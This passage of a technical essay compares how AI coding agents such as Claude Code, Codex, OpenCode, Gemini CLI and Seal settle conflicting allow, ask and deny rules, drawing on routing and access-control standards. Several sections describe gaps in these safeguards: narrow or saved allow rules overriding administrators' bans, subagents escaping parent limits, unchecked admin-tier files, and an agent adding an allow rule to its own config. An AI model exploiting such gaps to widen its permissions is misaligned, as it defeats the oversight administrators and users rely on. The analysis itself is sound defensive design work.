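All of these methods except counting require the software to tell whether M(r) is a subset of M(s). The sets may be infinite, so the software has to work from the patterns. Go compares two patterns segment by segment. If one has fixed text wherever the other has a wildcard, the first is more specific. If each has fixed text where the other has a wildcard, they conflict. Go makes these comparisons when the developer registers a pattern, so they don't delay requests. It uses an index to skip pairs that can't conflict.

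The work needed to decide whether one pattern contains another depends on what a wildcard can express. *An Analysis of Decision Problems for Relational Pattern Languages under Various Constraints* (Jansen, Nowotka and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem for patterns made of fixed letters and variables. If each variable occurs once and stands for at least one letter, an algorithm can decide containment in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the patterns' length. The paper also describes a method that always reaches an answer when these variables may be empty, as an asterisk may, by converting both patterns to finite automata.

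If a variable can occur twice in a pattern and must stand for the same text both times, containment becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every pair of patterns. A rule such as "copy any file to a backup with the same name" would need such a variable. Ordinary asterisks match independently of one another, so containment is decidable for the git patterns in the running example. The difficulty with those patterns is that sometimes neither contains the other.

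### Where specificity always gives an answer

A designer can avoid unranked matches by limiting what patterns can express. Suppose rules apply to a single field and each specifies the words a command must start with, such as `git`, `git push` or `git push origin`. The proof for IP prefixes then applies with words instead of bits, and the matching rule with the most words is the narrowest. Each position must hold one fixed word, because if rule authors can list alternatives, "git push or fetch" and "git push or pull" both match `git push`, and neither contains the other.

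Folders also always give one longest match if every file and folder has exactly one parent. Reeder and colleagues rely on this condition when they describe files and folders as a strict hierarchy. The folders that contain a file's real location form a chain, so the rule for the innermost one decides. Host names form a tree when read from the right, so `*.docs.example.com` lies inside `*.example.com`.

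These limits make the rules less expressive. A list of word prefixes can't single out every git command that ends in `main`, and a folder rule can't single out every file named `.env`. The guarantee also holds for only one field at a time. Even if files and agents are each organized in a strict tree, rules that combine the two can still cross.

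## Permission systems in which the most specific rule wins

The patterns in the running example are nested, so one matching rule is always the narrowest. If the software applies only that rule, the results for the calls are as follows.

| Call | Matching rules | Narrowest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 `git status` | R0, R1 | R1 | allow |
| C2 `git push origin main` | R0, R1, R2 | R2 | deny |
| C3 `git push origin docs` | R0, R1, R2, R3 | R3 | allow |
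| C4 `terraform apply` | R0 | R0 | ask |

R0 behaves like a default route: it matches all four calls but decides only C4.

### A deny rule in place of a default route

Roo Code, a coding agent for the Visual Studio Code editor, applied the most specific rule to shell commands. Users kept one list of prefixes for commands that could run without approval and another for commands to refuse. Roo Code added the second list in July 2025 (Roo Code, 2025). Roo Code's *Auto-Approving Actions* describes the rule: the longest matching prefix determines the outcome, and a command is refused if the two lists tie. As in IP routing, two matching prefixes of equal length must be identical, so a tie means that the same prefix is on both lists. A command that matches neither list waits for approval.

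For production systems, Roo Code suggests denying everything and then allowing a few safe prefixes. Its sample settings allow `git`, `npm run` and `echo`, and deny `git push`, `npm publish`, `rm`, `sudo` and `*`, which matches every command.

| Command | Longest allow match | Longest deny match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | `git` | `*` | runs |
| `git push origin main` | `git` | `git push` | blocked |
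| `npm run build` | `npm run` | `*` | runs |
| `npm install` | none | `*` | blocked |
| `terraform apply` | none | `*` | blocked |

Any other matching prefix overrides the asterisk, so it works like a "blackhole" default route, which discards packets. Because every command now matches something, Roo Code never uses its own fallback, which is to wait for a person to decide, and it refuses `terraform apply` instead.

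Only two of the five deny entries change any result. No allow prefix covers `npm publish`, `rm` or `sudo`, so the asterisk would block them anyway, just as rule C in Chapman's packet filter already blocked what rule B was meant to block. The three extra entries protect against later edits. If the user later allows `npm`, for example, the `npm publish` entry will keep that command blocked.

A deny prefix can look useful but fail to match the command it is meant to block. Roo Code's list of high-risk commands to deny includes `curl | sh`, shorthand for downloading a script and running it at once. A real command of this kind has a web address after `curl`, so it doesn't begin with that text. The asterisk in the template still blocks the command, but a user who copied the entry into a list without the asterisk would get no protection from it. Roo Code also has a check that doesn't depend on prefixes.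 It withholds automatic approval from an allowed command if the command contains certain risky shell substitutions.

### Roo Code's end and Kilo Code's change of rule

Roo Code is no longer maintained. Its team announced in April that it would archive the extension's code on May 15, after more than three million downloads (Roo Code, 2026). A community fork, Zoo Code, continues the project, though Brethof AI's *Zoo Code for VS Code review* calls its future uncertain.

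The better-known fork, Kilo Code, has dropped the longest-prefix rule. The company started from Roo Code's code in 2025, then rebuilt its extension on OpenCode's server and released the result in April 2026 (Kilo, 2026). Only the old 5.x version still contains the code derived from Roo Code. In the current version, the last matching rule wins, as in OpenCode. In an example from Kilo's *Agent Permissions*, a list first allows `uv *`, a family of Python commands, and then requires approval for `*`. Every `uv` command prompts the user because the catch-all comes later.

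Rule precedence is easy to get wrong. Kilo's guide for people leaving Roo Code includes a sample code-review agent with three shell rules in this order: allow `git diff*`, allow `git log*`, deny `*`. The agent could run both git commands under longest prefix match, but Kilo now documents that the last matching rule wins, so the final deny rule blocks them both.

### Scoring the patterns

Symbiotic Code, another coding agent, does choose the rule with the longest prefix, whether that rule is allow, ask or deny. It measures the prefix by counting the characters before the pattern's first asterisk. In the running example, R0 has none, R1 has 4, R2 has 9 and R3 has 20, so the four calls get the results shown in the table at the start of this section.

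The count works less well for files. One of Symbiotic Code's sample configurations asks before writing to `*`, allows `src/**` and denies `*.env`. Files named `.env` often hold passwords and keys. A single asterisk doesn't match a slash, so if the agent tries to write `src/.env`, the deny rule doesn't apply and `src/**` allows the write. Changing the deny rule to `**/*.env` would make it match, but that pattern scores zero because it starts with an asterisk. `src/**` scores four, so the agent could still write the file. These are crossing patterns, and the one whose fixed text comes first scores higher.

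Seal, a coding agent from Sealed Security, counts words instead. It is a small project, with 368 recorded changes in its public code repository. A background program checks each call against a signed file of rules, and Seal's *Specificity scores* sets out how it ranks the rules that allow a call or ask about it:

| How the pattern matches the command | Score |
|---|---|
| The pattern is exactly the command | 1,000 |
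| The command begins with the pattern's N fixed words | 100 × N |
| The pattern is the catch-all `*` | 1 |
| The pattern does not match | 0 |

Suppose the file has an ask rule for `cargo:*`, which covers all commands of a build tool for the Rust programming language, and an allow rule for `cargo build:*`. The command `cargo build --release` scores 100 against the first pattern and 200 against the second, so it runs without a prompt. `cargo install` matches only the first, so Seal prompts the user. If an ask rule and an allow rule have equal scores, the ask rule wins. If two rules with equal scores also have the same effect, the earlier entry wins.

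The scores usually agree with the subset definition of specificity, but the formula can fail for long patterns. A pattern with eleven fixed words and a trailing wildcard scores 1,100, so it beats an exact match for the same command. Few commands are that long, though one with many options can be.

Seal recommends asking before running any command in a family, then allowing chosen commands within it. Allowing the whole family and asking only about specific subcommands also works under the scoring, but any subcommand the rule writer forgot runs without a prompt. The running example and Roo Code's template both have this problem, because they allow git in general and then block pushes. Neither stops `git reset --hard`, which can throw away uncommitted work.

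For file paths, Seal multiplies the number of fixed folder names at the start of a pattern by 1,000,000 and adds the number of fixed characters anywhere in it. This has the same problem as Symbiotic Code's count. An ask rule for `**/*.env` loses to an allow rule for `src/**`, because the second pattern starts with a fixed folder and the first doesn't.

A deny rule for those files would still block the call, however. Seal leaves deny rules out of the scoring, and a matching deny rule blocks the call whatever score an allow rule has. C3, the push to the documentation branch, is therefore the only call in the running example that Seal decides differently. R3 matches it exactly and scores 1,000, but Seal blocks it because R2, a deny rule, also matches.

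### Fixed levels instead of scores

In Datasette, a tool for publishing databases, a permission rule can apply at three levels, according to *How permissions are resolved*: one resource such as a table, the database that contains it, or everything. A rule for the table beats a rule for the database, which beats a global rule. If rules at the same level disagree, the deny rule wins.

| Rules that match a request for a table | Result |
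|---|---|
| global allow | allow |
| global allow, database deny | deny |
| database deny, table allow | allow |
| table allow, table deny | deny |
| none | deny |

Each table belongs to one database, so the levels always form a chain and crossing patterns can't occur. This structure also means an author can't write a rule for, say, all tables whose names end in "private".

A newly installed Datasette site denies any action that no rule covers, but it is open to the public because built-in global allow rules cover actions such as viewing a table. The `--default-deny` option removes these rules, which has the same effect as deleting a router's default route. Even the "root" user gets access through a global allow rule, which a narrower deny rule in the site's configuration can override.

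### Short exceptions, in any order

The main advantage of letting the most specific rule win is that an exception takes one line. R3 opens one branch, and its author doesn't have to change R2 or list the branches that stay closed. In a system where deny always overrides allow, the same policy would need a deny rule for every other push, including pushes to branches that don't exist yet.

The order of the rules in the file also no longer matters. Four rules can be ordered in 24 ways, and if the most specific rule wins, all 24 give the results in the table at the start of this section. If the last match wins, only the order R0, R1, R2, R3 gives those results.

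Seal argues against lists in which the first match wins because the author of a long file can't remember whether the broad prompt stands above or below the narrow allow, and moving a line changes the agent's behavior without warning. Kilo's sample reviewing agent supports the same argument against last-match lists. Seal offers no measurements, but Reeder and colleagues measured how accurately people write rules when the most specific one wins. Seal's argument also doesn't favor specificity over letting the strictest rule win, since that approach ignores file order too.

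### A narrow allow from anyone

The most specific rule wins no matter who wrote it. In the running example, one author wrote both R2 and R3 and wanted the exception. Suppose instead that an administrator wrote R2 to stop agents from publishing anything, and that R3 came from a file in somebody's project. The rules are the same, so C3 still runs. The administrator can't reliably block a class of commands, because any narrower allow rule lets some of them through. It may let through most of them. For example, `git push origin *` is narrower than `git push *` but covers most pushes.

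A narrow allow rule can override a ban without anyone meaning to evade it. Symbiotic Code merges a team's rule file with a developer's local file, which also stores approvals saved at a prompt. When a developer chooses "Allow always" for a commit, the agent saves an allow rule for `git commit *`. If the team later denies all git commands with `git *`, the saved approval still wins because it has 11 fixed characters and the ban has 4. The agent can therefore keep making commits. If both files contain the same pattern, the local rule replaces the team's, so a developer can also override a ban without a narrower rule.

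Symbiotic Code also rereads its rules at every tool call, so an allow rule that the agent managed to add to one of these files would take effect immediately.

### Routers compare length before trust

Routers have the same conflict and settle it in favor of the more specific route. They rank the sources of their routes by a number that Cisco, a maker of routers, calls *administrative distance*, with lower numbers meaning more trust. By default, a directly connected network has distance 0, a route typed in by an administrator has 1, and routes learned through the protocols EIGRP, OSPF and RIP have 90, 110 and 120. A route with distance 255 never enters the table. But the router compares distances only when two sources offer the same prefix. Routes with different prefixes all go into the table, and the router picks the one with the longest prefix that matches the packet's destination.

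One of Cisco's examples has three overlapping routes:

| Route | Source | Administrative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 192.168.32.0/26 | EIGRP | 90 |
| 192.168.32.0/24 | RIP | 120 |
| 192.168.32.0/19 | OSPF | 110 |

A packet for 192.168.32.100 falls outside the /26, which ends at 192.168.32.63, but inside the other two blocks. The router uses the /24 from RIP, although it ranks OSPF above RIP.

If a router compared routes by trust (administrative distance) before prefix length, the default route would no longer serve as a fallback. An administrator often enters that route by hand, which gives it a distance of 1. It would then take precedence over every route the router had learned from its neighbors, and nearly all traffic would follow it.

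On February 24, 2008, YouTube went offline for much of the world because routers compare prefix length first. Pakistan's government had ordered the country's internet providers to block the site. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), written the same day, points out that the obvious tool was an access control list, which filters packets by address. Pakistan Telecom used routing instead. According to *The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008), the company apparently set up a route inside its own network that discarded traffic for 208.65.153.0/24. It then announced that block to its upstream provider, PCCW Global, which passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet.

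YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. The /24 covered 256 of them, including all of YouTube's web servers. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a report by the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe, reconstructs the contest from recorded route announcements:

| Time (UTC) | Announcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the /24 | It is longer than YouTube's /22, so YouTube's traffic goes to Pakistan |
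| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | The lengths tie, so other criteria decide and Pakistan Telecom still attracts some traffic |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two /25 halves of that block | Routers that receive these send the traffic to YouTube |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The hijack ends |

According to Brown and colleagues, 97 networks were carrying the false route by 18:49:30, less than two minutes after it was first seen. YouTube's original announcement remained in place and valid, but routers that had received the /24 no longer used YouTube's route for those addresses.

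YouTube responded by announcing even more specific prefixes, which only partly worked. In RIPE NCC's records, 105 of the routers that supply it with data had the /24, but only 21 had one of the /25s. Brown and colleagues reject the idea that every network should defend itself this way by announcing its addresses in blocks of 256, because routing tables would grow to around 10 million entries and an attacker could still announce a smaller block. They recommend that providers filter their customers' announcements. Such a filter checks whether the sender has any right to the addresses before any router compares prefix lengths, so PCCW Global could have used one to drop the /24 on arrival.

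An administrator whose broad deny rule loses to a project's narrow allow rule is in YouTube's position. The problem is easier to fix for agents than for the internet, because an agent's software reads each rule from a known file and can record where it came from, while a distant router couldn't readily verify whether Pakistan Telecom had a right to those addresses.

### Ranking the authors or exempting denials

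To protect an administrator's ban, a designer can compare the authority of the rules' sources first and use specificity only among rules from the same source. With this ordering, if R2 comes from the administrator and R3 from a project file, R2 blocks C3 however narrow R3 is. Gemini CLI's priority tiers also put the source first.

This brings back the problem that routers avoid by comparing length first. If the administrator also writes R0 as a default, it outranks every user and project rule, so a user who allows `git status` still gets a prompt for it. Administrators in such a system should write only rules they mean to be final, and leave the catch-all to the least authoritative source. An administrator's broad allow also overrides a user's narrow deny, which doesn't improve safety. For example, if the administrator allows `git *`, a user can't stop the agent from pushing.

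Datasette handles one of its sources, the access token, better. A token lets a program act for a user and can carry its own restrictions. Datasette applies these after the ordinary rules, and they can remove access but never grant it. An agent could treat every source this way. The most specific matching rule within each source would decide that source's result, and the agent would apply the strictest result. The administrator's ban on pushes would then still apply despite the project's exception, as would the user's ban despite the administrator's broad allow rule. A source with no matching rule would have to leave the decision to the others. OpenCode protects the deny rules in its configuration, which an approval saved at a prompt can never override.

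Seal's solution does not need to rank rule authors, because it uses specificity only to choose between allow and ask. No allow rule can override a deny rule, whoever wrote either. The drawback is that R3 has no effect. An author who wants to allow pushes only to the documentation branch has to change R2 from deny to ask. C3 then runs, but C2 waits for a person, who may approve it by mistake.

Ask rules don't have this protection, so a narrow allow rule can still remove a prompt that an administrator wanted. Seal partly makes up for this by signing its rule file. Any change to the file alters the signed fingerprint and requires a new approval, so no one can add a rule unnoticed. But the developer who wanted the exception may be the one who approves it, rather than the administrator.

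## Permission systems in which the strictest, last or highest-priority rule wins

Seal lets any matching deny rule block a call but still uses specificity to choose between allow and ask. Several better-known agents don't use specificity at all and instead compare the matching rules' effects, positions in a list, or assigned priority numbers.

### The strictest effect decides

Score allow as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, and let R(c) be the set of rules that match a call c. Under *strictest-wins*,

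result(c) = max { effect(r) : r ∈ R(c) },

and the fallback applies if R(c) is empty. Neither the width of a pattern nor its place in the file appears in the formula.

In Claude Code, the strictest matching rule wins. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Anthropic says that "rule specificity doesn't change the order". In its example, a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code blocks both. An ask rule also overrides a narrower allow rule.

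A Codex rule can have the effect "forbidden", "prompt" or "allow", and when several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest effect. When Codex splits a line into several commands, it applies the strictest result among them to the whole line, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't approve `git add . && rm -rf /`. OpenAI also provides a test command that prints the strictest decision and every rule that matched, which helps users find the rule that caused a refusal.

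Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, adds levels above and below the three effects. Zed's *Tool Permissions* ranks them from highest to lowest:

| Rank | What Zed checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built-in rules against commands such as `rm -rf /` | block |
| 2 | `always_deny` patterns | block |
| 3 | `always_confirm` patterns | ask |
| 4 | `always_allow` patterns | run |
| 5 | The default for the tool | run, ask or block |
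| 6 | The global default | run, ask or block |

No setting can switch off the built-in rules, which stop the agent from deleting the whole disk, the home folder, the current folder or its parent. The two lowest levels are fallbacks, and the narrower one wins. In one of Zed's sample configurations, the global default lets tools run without approval but the terminal's default requires it, so the agent needs approval to run `terraform apply` but not to make an ordinary file edit. A Zed user can therefore make an exception to a broad refusal if the refusal is a default, not a deny rule.

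In the running example, the results depend on whether the author writes R0 as an ask rule or deletes it and makes ask the fallback. If R0 is an ask rule, C1 (`git status`) matches both R0 and R1, and the agent asks because ask (1) is stricter than allow (0). R2 blocks both pushes, C2 and C3, and the agent asks before running C4. R1 and R3 have no effect, because R0 also matches every call they allow. If ask is the fallback instead, C1 runs and the other three results stay the same.

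In Zed, that is the difference between an `always_confirm` pattern that matches everything and a default of "confirm". Codex users can't make this mistake because every pattern must include at least the first word of a command, so no pattern can match every command.

### What an added rule can change

Let A be the set of calls that some allow rule matches, and let K and D be the corresponding sets for ask rules and deny rules. If the fallback is ask, the calls that run without a prompt are

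A ∖ (K ∪ D),

which means everything in A that is in neither K nor D. A new deny rule enlarges D, so it can only take calls out of this set. A new allow rule enlarges A but leaves K and D as they were. It can release calls that no rule matched before, but never one that a deny or ask rule matches. Under most-specific-wins, by contrast, adding R3 releases C3 from R2.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, judge how easy a policy language is to reason about partly by how a policy behaves as it grows. Strictest-wins does well by this measure because anyone who finds a matching deny rule knows the request will be denied without reading the rest of the file.

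Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its cloud products, comes with machine-checked proofs of similar guarantees. Its policies either permit or forbid a request, with nothing that corresponds to ask. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give the decision procedure. The software collects the policies that the request satisfies, then allows the request only if they include at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. Using Lean, a program that checks proofs, they proved that:

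- Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy evaluates to true.
- Cedar denies a request if no permit policy evaluates to true.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy evaluated to true.

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* adds that the order of the policies makes no difference, which AWS also proved. In its example, a photo-sharing site has one policy that lets Jane's friends view the photos in her trips album and another that forbids people to do anything with photos tagged "private" in someone else's account. When Jane's friend Alice tries to open a private photo of a receipt, both policies apply and Cedar denies the request. The site's designers could write that prohibition once, without knowing what Jane would later share.

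These proofs have limits. Cedar counts only policies that evaluate to true, so it ignores a forbid policy that stops with an error, for example because the policy refers to an attribute the photo lacks. An optional validator looks for such errors before the policies go into use. The proofs are also about a model of Cedar rather than the program that makes decisions, which is written in another language, Rust. Cutler and colleagues have found nearly two dozen bugs by comparing the two on random inputs.

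Because deny and ask rules can only restrict, an agent can accept them from a source that it wouldn't trust to grant permissions. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in a project's shared settings file immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder. A hostile project could use deny rules to obstruct the agent's work, but not to widen its permissions.

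In Claude Code, a deny rule from the administrator, the user, the project or the command line blocks a call even if rules from the other sources allow it, so deny rules don't need to be ranked by source.

### Exceptions to a broad deny

The drawback is that an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, so R3 has no effect. Changing R2 from deny to ask makes R3 work in Seal but not in Claude Code, where the ask rule also overrides R3 and the user gets a prompt for every push to the documentation branch.

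Alternatively, the author can drop R1 and R2, allow `git status`, `git diff *` and `git push origin docs`, and set the fallback for everything else to ask. C1 and C3 then run, while C2 and C4 wait for a person to decide. If the fallback is deny, the agent blocks C2 and C4. However, the author now has to list every harmless git command and loses the guarantee a deny rule provides. Without one, an allow rule for `git push *` from any trusted source would allow pushes to every branch.

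The author can also put the exception inside the prohibition. Cedar's policy on private photos, for example, exempts photos in the person's own account. Claude Code's shell patterns can't hold such conditions, but a hook can. A user could allow all git commands and attach a hook that blocks every push except the one to the documentation branch. The hook would have to parse the command text correctly, which can be difficult. Only someone who can edit the prohibition can add this kind of exception, as an administrator would want.

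Rewriting a prohibition can change more than its author intends. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do application in which one policy lets every user create lists and view their own, and another forbids interns to create lists. In their example, someone replaces both with a single policy that excludes interns from both actions. Cedar's analysis software, which searches for a request that gets different results under two sets of policies, finds that an intern named aaron can no longer view his own lists.

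Claude Code has a limited form of exception for reading and editing files. A deny or ask pattern that starts with an exclamation mark removes files from the patterns listed before it. If a settings file denies reading `*.env` and then lists `!sample.env`, Claude Code blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except those named `sample.env`. With the two lines the other way round, it blocks them all. Several limits apply:

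- An exception affects only rules from the same source, so a project file can't reopen what an administrator has blocked.
- It can't reopen part of a folder that a rule blocks as a whole. If a user denies `secrets/**`, adding `!secrets/public/**` changes nothing.
- Claude Code reads the exception relative to the current folder, so it never reaches a rule whose path starts at the home folder or the root of the disk.

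These exceptions work on patterns for file paths, not on patterns for shell commands, so they offer no way to write R3.

### The last matching rule decides

OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so users make a rule an exception by placing it later in the list. OpenCode advises them to put broad rules first. In the order R0, R1, R2, R3, the four calls in the running example get allow, deny, allow and ask, the same results as under most-specific-wins. In the reverse order, R0 comes last and matches everything, so OpenCode asks the user about all four calls.

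That failure is inconvenient but safe, whereas others are unsafe. C2, the push to the main branch, matches R0, R1 and R2. In 8 of the 24 possible orders, R1 comes last of those three, and OpenCode runs the push that R2 was meant to stop.

List order also settles conflicts that specificity can't. The patterns `git push *` and `git * main` overlap and neither is narrower, but one of them comes later in the list. A last-match list can also reproduce both of the other methods. Sorting nested rules from broad to narrow makes the most specific rule win, and putting allow rules first, then ask rules, then deny rules makes the strictest win. For instance, the order R1, R3, R0, R2 gives ask, deny, deny and ask. But nothing keeps the list sorted when somebody edits it, and an allow rule added at the end overrides every earlier deny rule for the calls it matches.

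Someone who writes a rule doesn't always control its final position, because OpenCode joins several lists of rules. It loads lower-priority configuration files first and adds each agent's own rules after all the global ones. A global rule that denies edits therefore loses to an agent's rule that allows them. This makes it easy for a team to give a builder and a reviewer different permissions, but it also means that a global deny rule is only a default that any agent's configuration can override.

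An agent can start a custom subagent to handle part of a task, and the subagent also runs under its own rules rather than a subset of its parent's. An agent that is not allowed to edit files could therefore start a subagent that is, unless a rule on subagents prevents it.

### Priority numbers and tiers

Gemini CLI replaces position with a number. Google sorts rules into five tiers by source, and the rule with the highest final priority wins.

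| Tier | Base | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | Gemini CLI itself |
| Extension | 2 | installed extensions |
| Workspace | 3 | the project folder (currently disabled) |
| User | 4 | the user |
| Admin | 5 | an administrator |

Within a tier, the author gives each rule a number from 0 to 999, and Gemini CLI computes

final priority = tier base + (rule's number / 1000).

The number can add at most 0.999, so no rule ever reaches the next tier. A user's strongest rule scores 4.999 and an administrator's weakest scores 5.000. (Worked examples on the same Google page use smaller bases for the upper tiers but rank them in the same order.)

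If a user gives the rules in the running example the numbers 10, 100, 200 and 300, their final priorities are 4.010, 4.100, 4.200 and 4.300, and the results are allow, deny, allow and ask. If the administrator supplies R2 instead, its final priority is 5.200, which is higher than R3's, so Gemini CLI blocks C3.

An administrator's allow rule, even at priority 5.000, also overrides a user's deny rule at 4.999, as in any system that ranks rules by source first. In Claude Code, the user's deny rule would still apply.

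A catch-all rule with a low priority works much like a default route. Google suggests giving priority 10 to a rule that makes the agent ask before using any tool from any MCP server. Google's sample rules for particular servers have priorities of 200 and 500, so they take precedence. The same catch-all with priority 900 would override them.

Software that ranks rules by source must also verify where each rule came from. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores the administrator's standard policy folder unless the system's root account owns it and other users can't write to it. This keeps out forged rules, but if an administrator sets the folder's permissions wrongly, Gemini CLI ignores every ban in it.

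Users can also load files into the Admin tier with a command-line option, and Gemini CLI doesn't check who owns those files. It ignores them if the standard folder already contains policies. If that folder has none, whoever starts the program can write rules at the highest tier.

### When a catch-all rule works as a default

Here are the results for the running example side by side.

| Ordering | C1 `git status` | C2 push to main | C3 push to docs | C4 `terraform apply` |
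|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific wins | allow | deny | allow | ask |
| Strictest wins, R0 as a rule | ask | deny | deny | ask |
| Strictest wins, R0 as the fallback | allow | deny | deny | ask |
| Last match wins, R0 to R3 | allow | deny | allow | ask |
| Last match wins, R3 to R0 | ask | ask | ask | ask |

A default route works because it applies only when no other route matches. A catch-all permission rule always behaves this way if the most specific rule wins. In an ordered list, it does so only if the rules' author gives it the lowest precedence, by putting it first in OpenCode or assigning it the lowest priority in Gemini CLI.

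When the strictest matching rule wins, the effect of a catch-all rule depends on whether it allows, asks or denies. A catch-all allow rule works as a default because every matching ask or deny rule overrides it. A catch-all ask rule makes all allow rules useless, and a catch-all deny rule makes every other rule useless. An operator who wants a cautious default therefore has to set it as the fallback that applies when no rule matches. In Claude Code, a rule that denies the whole shell tool also hides that tool from the model.

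Copying rules between products can change their effect. If an OpenCode list starts with a catch-all ask rule, moving it to Claude Code may cause a prompt for every shell command. Moving rules from Claude Code to OpenCode is more dangerous. The order of shell rules doesn't matter in Claude Code, so a user may have put deny rules above a broad allow rule. OpenCode would apply the allow rule because it comes last.

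### The standard combining algorithms

Access-control designers named several of these orderings long before AI agents needed them. The standards body OASIS publishes the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), in which each policy specifies a *combining algorithm* for its rules.

| XACML algorithm | What happens when several rules apply | Similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | one deny is enough to deny | Claude Code, Codex, Zed |
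| Permit-overrides | one permit is enough to permit | none of these |
| First-applicable | the first one in the list decides | Gemini CLI, which checks from the highest priority down |
| Only-one-applicable | the result is "Indeterminate" | none of these |

OpenCode's method is first-applicable with the list read from last rule to first. Only-one-applicable works on whole policies. If each rule in the running example were its own policy, only-one-applicable would decide only C4, because every other call matches at least two rules.

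The XACML edition published by ITU (2013) also lists deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. These set both which decision takes precedence and the default result. For example, deny-unless-permit denies whenever no rule permits. None of the standard algorithms ranks rules by specificity, although OASIS lets users define their own algorithms.

XACML can also combine policies that use different algorithms. OASIS gives the example of personal data, where the person it describes sets part of the disclosure policy and the company holding it sets another part. An agent that evaluated each source's rules separately and then applied the strictest result would similarly be combining its sources with deny-overrides.

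### Products that mix orderings

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud services, checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an allow rule beats an ask rule, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. In the mode where the agent pauses for approval, the results for the running example are allow, deny, deny and ask, even when R0 is written as a rule. Because ask rules come last, a catch-all ask rule works as a default. Docker's agent uses the same order.

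The drawback is that ask rules offer little protection. In Azure SRE Agent, only an administrator can write ask and deny rules for everyone, but any user can add an allow rule for one conversation. Microsoft presents this as a way for an engineer to skip approval for a tool they have already checked. But the pattern `*` matches all tools, so one allow rule can also override all the administrator's ask rules for the rest of that conversation, though deny rules still apply.

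Claude Code uses a different ordering in its sandbox. The University of Vermont guide explains that sandbox settings from different sources merge, and that settings allowing a path to be read override those denying it, an ordering known as permit-overrides. This allows exceptions, such as blocking a home folder but reopening one project inside it. But it also lets users loosen an administrator's sandbox restrictions, whereas they can't override a deny rule in the administrator's permission settings. The guide recommends permission rules for paths that Claude should never access.

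Whether an ask rule applies to a sandboxed command also depends on how broad the rule is. With default settings, a sandboxed command runs without a prompt even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool, because the sandbox takes the place of that prompt. A narrower ask rule, such as one for `git push *`, still triggers a prompt. In Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent prepares a plan before making changes, the broad rule also triggers a prompt for sandboxed commands.

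OpenCode, which otherwise follows the last matching rule, applies the strictest result when a single patch changes several files. The last matching rule decides the result for each file separately. OpenCode then denies the whole patch if any file gets a deny, and otherwise asks if any file gets an ask. List order can't determine the single decision needed for the patch, because the results belong to different files.

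### Precedence between layers

Permission rules aren't the only layer that can decide a call. Other layers, such as hooks, can too, and some can override a deny rule that no allow rule can. In Claude Code, a hook can block a call or force a prompt, but a hook that returns "allow" doesn't cancel a matching deny or ask rule, so the strictest result wins across both layers. In Azure SRE Agent, by contrast, a user-defined hook that returns "allow" skips every layer below it, including the administrator's deny rules. Microsoft limits the risk by letting only administrators create hooks and by logging every override.

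Claude Code also has extensions called mods, some of which can approve calls. On a computer with an administrator's managed settings, or in a session under a company login, a mod cannot override a deny rule unless the organization allows it. Without either, a mod that a user installs can approve a call that the user's deny rules would block.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes three requirements for how layers should interact and gives results for Crewroom, its author's own agent.

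| Requirement | Result in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| The software decides deny rules, and refusals that guard protected paths or the sandbox, before any mode, hook, automatic checker or approval prompt | did not hold |
| No later layer can turn a refusal or an ask rule into an allow | passed its tests |
| An allow rule in a project file takes effect only after the user trusts the folder | passed its tests |

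An agent can fail the first requirement and still meet the second. If an early layer approves a call and ends the process, the software never reaches the deny rule, so no later layer has overturned a refusal. For permission-system failures, the paper reports only the verdict, so it is unclear which layer was at fault in Crewroom.

The paper lists several ways such failures occur. A hook's approval may override a deny rule, or an old "always allow" may override a newer denial. The paper recommends looking for these failures by testing every combination of rule type, mode, hook answer and warning from the automatic checker, and confirming that the strongest refusal wins each time.

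This evidence comes from one private application, which its builder tested and scored. "Passed" means that no test case broke the requirement. The failure is still informative because the builder had written the requirement down and knew what to look for. Choosing the strictest rule doesn't protect a call that another layer has already approved.

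## What happens when no rule matches

If the user deletes R0 from the running example, no rule matches C4 (`terraform apply`). The order of the rules then no longer matters, and the fallback alone determines whether the agent changes the user's cloud infrastructure.

Since the 1970s, the standard answer in computer security has been the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which is to refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, because people who write rules forget things. If someone leaves `git diff` off a list of allowed commands, the software refuses a harmless command, and somebody notices within the day and adds it to the list. But if the rules instead list forbidden commands and someone forgets `git reset --hard`, everything seems to work until the agent runs it and throws away somebody's changes.

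A router without a default route drops any packet that matches no route, and Cedar likewise denies any request that no policy permits. Agent products mostly don't deny unmatched requests automatically, at least when a person is present.

### New commands and new tools

A network operator can divide up every address, but a model composes new commands as it works, often joining several programs with options that no one has used together before. Some of those commands will match no rule, however long the list of rules grows.

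When a user connects an MCP server, the agent gains every tool the server offers, and the user's existing rules probably name none of them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a remote tool can also change its behavior at any point after the user approves it. The fallback doesn't apply to the changed tool, because the old allow rule still matches.

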